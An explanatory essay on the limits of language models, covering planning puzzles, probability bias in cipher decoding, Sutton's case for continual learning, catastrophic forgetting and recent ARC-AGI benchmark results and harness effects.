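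Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and a pretrained GPT-2. The networks fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of exactly the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or about 20% of the time with five paths. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

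The model could still solve this puzzle if a program checked its answers. With five paths, ten independent attempts would include a correct one 89% of the time. But a plan with ten such choices in a row has almost 10 million combinations, and trying them all soon becomes impractical.

### What has fixed the puzzle

The simplest fix is to have the model write the path backward, from the goal to the start. Each step then has only one possible answer, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. This works because the researchers knew which order was easy. A novelist may have to choose the ending before writing the opening, but the published book doesn't record the order of her decisions. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels learn to write contrived plots for this reason, though they did not test it.

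They also tried replacing the correct answer with meaningless placeholder tokens during training, so the model had to predict every point on the path from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, where the model learned the last points first and then moved back toward the start. On most puzzles, the networks could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, and notes that ordinary training fails even with two short paths.

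Later researchers have changed the training data or the objective. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) rearranges the training text so that information about later tokens appears earlier. Rofin and colleagues list Edward Hu and colleagues' belief state transformer among the responses. It learns to predict the next token from the preceding text and the previous token from the following text. Multi-token prediction has a similar aim.

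Reasoning models can avoid the problem more directly by writing the backward path in their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning could encourage this, since it rewards the finished path without showing the model any part of it. The reward would probably help much less if the model had to answer immediately, because earning it would again depend on getting the first step right in a single attempt.

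### Planning a rhyme

The puzzle shows that next-token training can fail to teach a model to look ahead, but it doesn't always fail. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, using the tracing method they had applied to the question about Dallas. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

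Features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a "green" feature instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The planned word therefore affected the words before it as well as the end of the line.

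The researchers did not find such features in every poem they examined, so this is evidence that a model can plan, but not that it usually does. In Gemma 2, which Rofin and colleagues studied, looking ahead seemed to be mostly a by-product of predicting the next word. Rhyme may be an exception, because a model that does not account for the rhyme until the last word will often have no good word left.

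Planning a rhyme may also be easier to learn than solving the path puzzle. A model with only a vague idea of the rhyme can still predict the line slightly better than one with no idea, so training can improve the plan gradually. In the puzzle, a partly correct plan does not improve the model's predictions.

Current models can do a lot of work before they write anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a rough estimate posted on a forum, puts Astra's 50% time horizon at around 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without written reasoning. The figure is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the set.

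### When the right answer is unlikely text

Another criticism starts from the fact that next-token training rewards a model for writing probable text. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Decoding is mechanical, so what the message says shouldn't matter. But in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

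Suppose that a model's decoding favors the correct word, "pear", over "year" by three to one, but "year" is 20 times as likely as "pear" in that sentence. If the model multiplies the two probabilities for each word, it will favor "year" by almost seven to one. This is a sensible way to read bad handwriting, but it causes errors when the message really contains an unlikely word.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable, even on tasks where it usually succeeded.

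The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks was smaller for o1 than for earlier models. o1 formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first. But on harder examples, it was better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse, and better at decoding text with letters shifted by 13 places, which is common online, than by 12.

Tests of later reasoning models gave mixed results. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that nonsense words were the hardest to encode with a shift cipher. In the only example tried with DeepSeek-R1, the model worked out the right letters but repeatedly treated them as suspect because the result wasn't English, then gave a wrong answer. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used nested sentences that were either plausible, like "The cheese that the mouse ate smelled", or implausible,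 with the mouse and the cheese swapped. For easy questions about the most complex sentences, written reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 14 percentage points on plausible sentences and 49 on implausible ones, so Claude relied much less on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences.

A model that can run code can avoid the problem for ciphers, because a short program decodes every message equally well. The problem is harder to avoid in research, where a model may assign a low probability to a correct new idea because nobody has written it before. The proofs that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning can overcome this bias in mathematics, where a checker accepts any valid proof, however strange it looks. But a human reviewer judging whether an idea is promising may have the same bias toward familiar ideas.

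## The objection that models stop learning after training

A model that proves a new theorem today will start its next conversation with the weights it had before. A mathematician who reads the proof may use its method for years, but the model gets the method back only if someone puts it in the prompt or trains the model on it. Richard Sutton thinks a system that doesn't keep learning can't lead to general intelligence, and he also objects to the data such systems are trained on.

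### Learning from consequences

Sutton argues in Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that human text shows a situation and what a person did in it, and implies that the model should do the same. The model learns to predict what people would say, not what will happen. An agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result and adjusts. It also has a goal, in the form of a reward, which determines whether an action was good.

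Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant whether to raise the price of umbrellas, and it answers that sales will hardly change. If sales then halve, that result usually never reaches the assistant. Even if the shopkeeper reports it, that affects only the rest of the conversation. Sutton would say that the assistant never made a prediction in the full sense, because even an unexpected outcome could not change the model.

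In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict a generation of agents that gain superhuman abilities mostly from experience. These agents would learn from one continuous stream of events over years, and their rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Silver and Sutton start from the premise that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to the summary in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

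Rewards in real life can take years to arrive. Sutton's solution is temporal difference learning, which computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes distant rewards count less. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, then takes a rook and raises the estimate to 0.7. It has received no reward yet, but δ is about 0.2, so training makes the capture more likely in similar positions without waiting for the game to end. Sutton says the same idea applies to goals as distant as building a company over ten years. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token of a solution the same credit.

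He expects an agent to learn much more from what it observes than from its rewards, and most of that learning can't happen in advance because the world is too big. A new employee becomes useful by learning what their clients like and how their company works, which no training corpus contains.

### Whether pretraining can be the starting point

Patel replied that a pretrained model's first attempts are reasonable enough to get some answers right, so it can then learn from experience. The experiments on reinforcement learning support him, since a network needs some successes to learn from.

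Sutton's first answer is that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth, and a system that imitates text has no right thing to say, so it has nothing to hold beliefs about. This seems too strong. Text often records what followed an action. For example, a programmer might write that she removed a line and the program crashed, and a model that predicts the second half of that sentence is predicting a consequence. Sutton is right that the action was hers and not the model's, but reinforcement learning also gives models goals and corrects their own attempts. He accepts this for mathematics, which he compares to planning, but says that in the physical world an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions.

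Sutton's second answer is that, historically, methods that rely on learning and large amounts of computation have kept outperforming methods built on human knowledge. He made this argument in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay that The Decoder ranks among the most influential in current AI research. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake but has always turned out to be one, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

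His best example is Go. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began with human games, and a later version that began with random play beat it. The later version played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can get that much practice at running an umbrella shop. Prior knowledge helps a learner more when experience is hard to get. In their own essay, Silver and Sutton praise AlphaProof, a system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million more by itself. This is close to what Patel proposed.

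They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants learn by trying things and that squirrels learn without schooling. He thought someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that seal hunting in the Arctic has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed with the example but considers such learning a thin layer on top of trial and error.

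### The prompt as a temporary store

Developers have practical reasons to keep weights fixed after release. Millions of people use the same model, so an update that teaches it about one company would change it for everyone and could reveal private information. Each update would also need new safety tests.

A deployed model therefore stores what it learns in its prompt, and keeps it only as long as the software does. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol played ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose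 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The weights were the same in both tests, so much of the apparent failure to learn was due to the software discarding what Sol had already worked out.

A system can also keep written notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rates each note from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), so that a bad guess is less likely to control later decisions. In Bedi (2026), *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, an agent using GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the games, and an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using those manuals. These are a company's own results on public games, but they show that knowledge can pass from one model to another without changing the weights of either.

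Notes work well for facts and rules that fit in a few pages, but less well for skills that take long practice. Reading a tennis manual, for example, doesn't give someone a good serve. Sutton thinks what an agent learns should go into its weights.

### Why new training damages old skills

Suppose a tiny network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. It then trains on a new case, where x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the right answer is 3. Because x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new case right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training on the new case alone never changes w₂.

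Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported this effect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Their network learned to add one to a number, then lost the ability while learning to add two. If training repeats the old case along with the new one, the tiny network does reach weights of 3 and −1. Developers use the same remedy, but it takes a lot of computation when the old data are much of the web.

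*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces forgetting by changing fewer weights. The model has a large set of memory slots, and each token uses only a few. To teach the model new facts, the researchers updated only the slots that the new text used much more than ordinary text does. Afterward, the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, had fallen by 11%, compared with 89% after training that changed all the weights and 71% after LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

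*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning harms a model's old skills less than training on supplied answers does, for the same gain on a new task. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because the model learns from solutions it already writes some of the time.

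In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own notes on a passage and train on them. The model then correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 32.7% before any training. But as it trained on notes for more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

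*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports better retention. Its method trains a model to respond without a worked example as it would with one in its prompt, which moves knowledge from the prompt into the weights. The model learned several skills in a row without losing the earlier ones. However, all of these experiments tested learning over a far shorter period than an employee's first year.

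### How much practice a new skill takes

In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind's network for Atari games had practiced each game for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the professional player it was compared with. Four years later, EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model of the game, slightly exceeded the human score on the median game after two hours of play. The original gap was therefore a weakness of one method, not of machine learning in general.

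Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to each fact during training to reach full storage capacity, while a person may remember a fact after hearing it once. But a language model can also use a fact mentioned only once if it is in the prompt.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made efficiency of this kind his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can produce high skill at almost any one task with enough training data, so he thinks skill alone reveals little. Leaving out several terms, his measure for systems that reach the same skill is

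intelligence ∝ average of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

where the average covers a range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the tasks go beyond what the system has practiced, priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it needed to learn the task. Two chess programs of equal strength would rank very differently if one had played 100 games and the other 5 million.

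In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls an interview in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. Chollet made those remarks in 2024, before reasoning models existed.

### The ARC-AGI record

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 has a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By July 2026 the record was 92.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

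Small systems improved almost as much. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner scored 91.25% using open-source AI without internet access, and four teams passed 85%, as the winning group reports in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026. Its score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a model finished 60% of the games. The company blog Noqta lists the first scores, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, and a later revision raised the best score at release to 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5% and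 GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24, and Astra reached 62.7% in September.

These figures come from ARC Prize's standard harness, but the default prompt changed between tests. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest earlier models with it, so some of the early scores might have been higher if it had.

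### Why 99.9% is a different measurement

Astra scored 99.9% using a fuller harness with the same two settings that had helped Sol. The table shows ARC Prize's results for Astra at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Fuller harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol's 38.3% with the fuller settings isn't a good comparison for Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games, where Sol also scored higher on the standard harness.

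The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard conditions as the fair way to compare developers. The fuller harness seems more appropriate for comparing models with people, since a person who plays a game doesn't lose her reasoning after each move. Astra, at maximum effort on that harness, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, which is the median for only the players who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

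ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but acknowledges that Astra has reached human parity on its measure. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game over the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Where the gains came from

The harness raised Astra's best score by 37 percentage points with no change to the weights. Other developers report similar effects. Strands Agents, for example, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own open-source software. This makes it less likely that Astra's result depends on a secret in OpenAI's harness, a concern raised by researchers cited in Live Science.

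Software can't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol on the standard harness, so most of the difference must come from training. Astra also doesn't seem to depend on long reasoning, since it scored 96.7% on the fuller harness with its reasoning effort set to none, although it could still write notes.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, credited much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 to refinement loops, a form of search in which a language model writes a program, tests it on the example grids and revises it, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025). These loops were overtaking methods that briefly retrain the model on each new puzzle, so changing the weights was not the best way to learn something new, at least on this test.

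Developers have not published how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, because its developers already knew the format of ARC-AGI-3, and that reinforcement learning could have rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Earlier practice matters for Chollet's definition because a count of actions measures only what a model learned during the game, not the practice it may have had on thousands of similar games beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the test, but they have rarely done practice designed for it.

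In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, raised a related objection to o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, because OpenAI had trained the model on many of the public puzzles. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that newer models had improved largely because they could run code, which supports his view that neural networks need symbolic tools. Astra's game-specific programs fit this reading, but its 62.7% on the standard harness fits less well because that harness has no code tool.

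ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI in a report that Chollet reviewed before publication. When o3 did well in 2024, he proposed as a practical criterion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of self-improving AI systems, neither of which is easy for ordinary people.

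Sutton's reply about mathematics applies less well to these games, because a player has to discover their rules by acting and seeing what happens. Astra does this, but each game lasts hours at most, and playing doesn't change its weights. If a company wanted the model to use information about its clients a year later, it would still have to maintain a file of notes or pay for more training.
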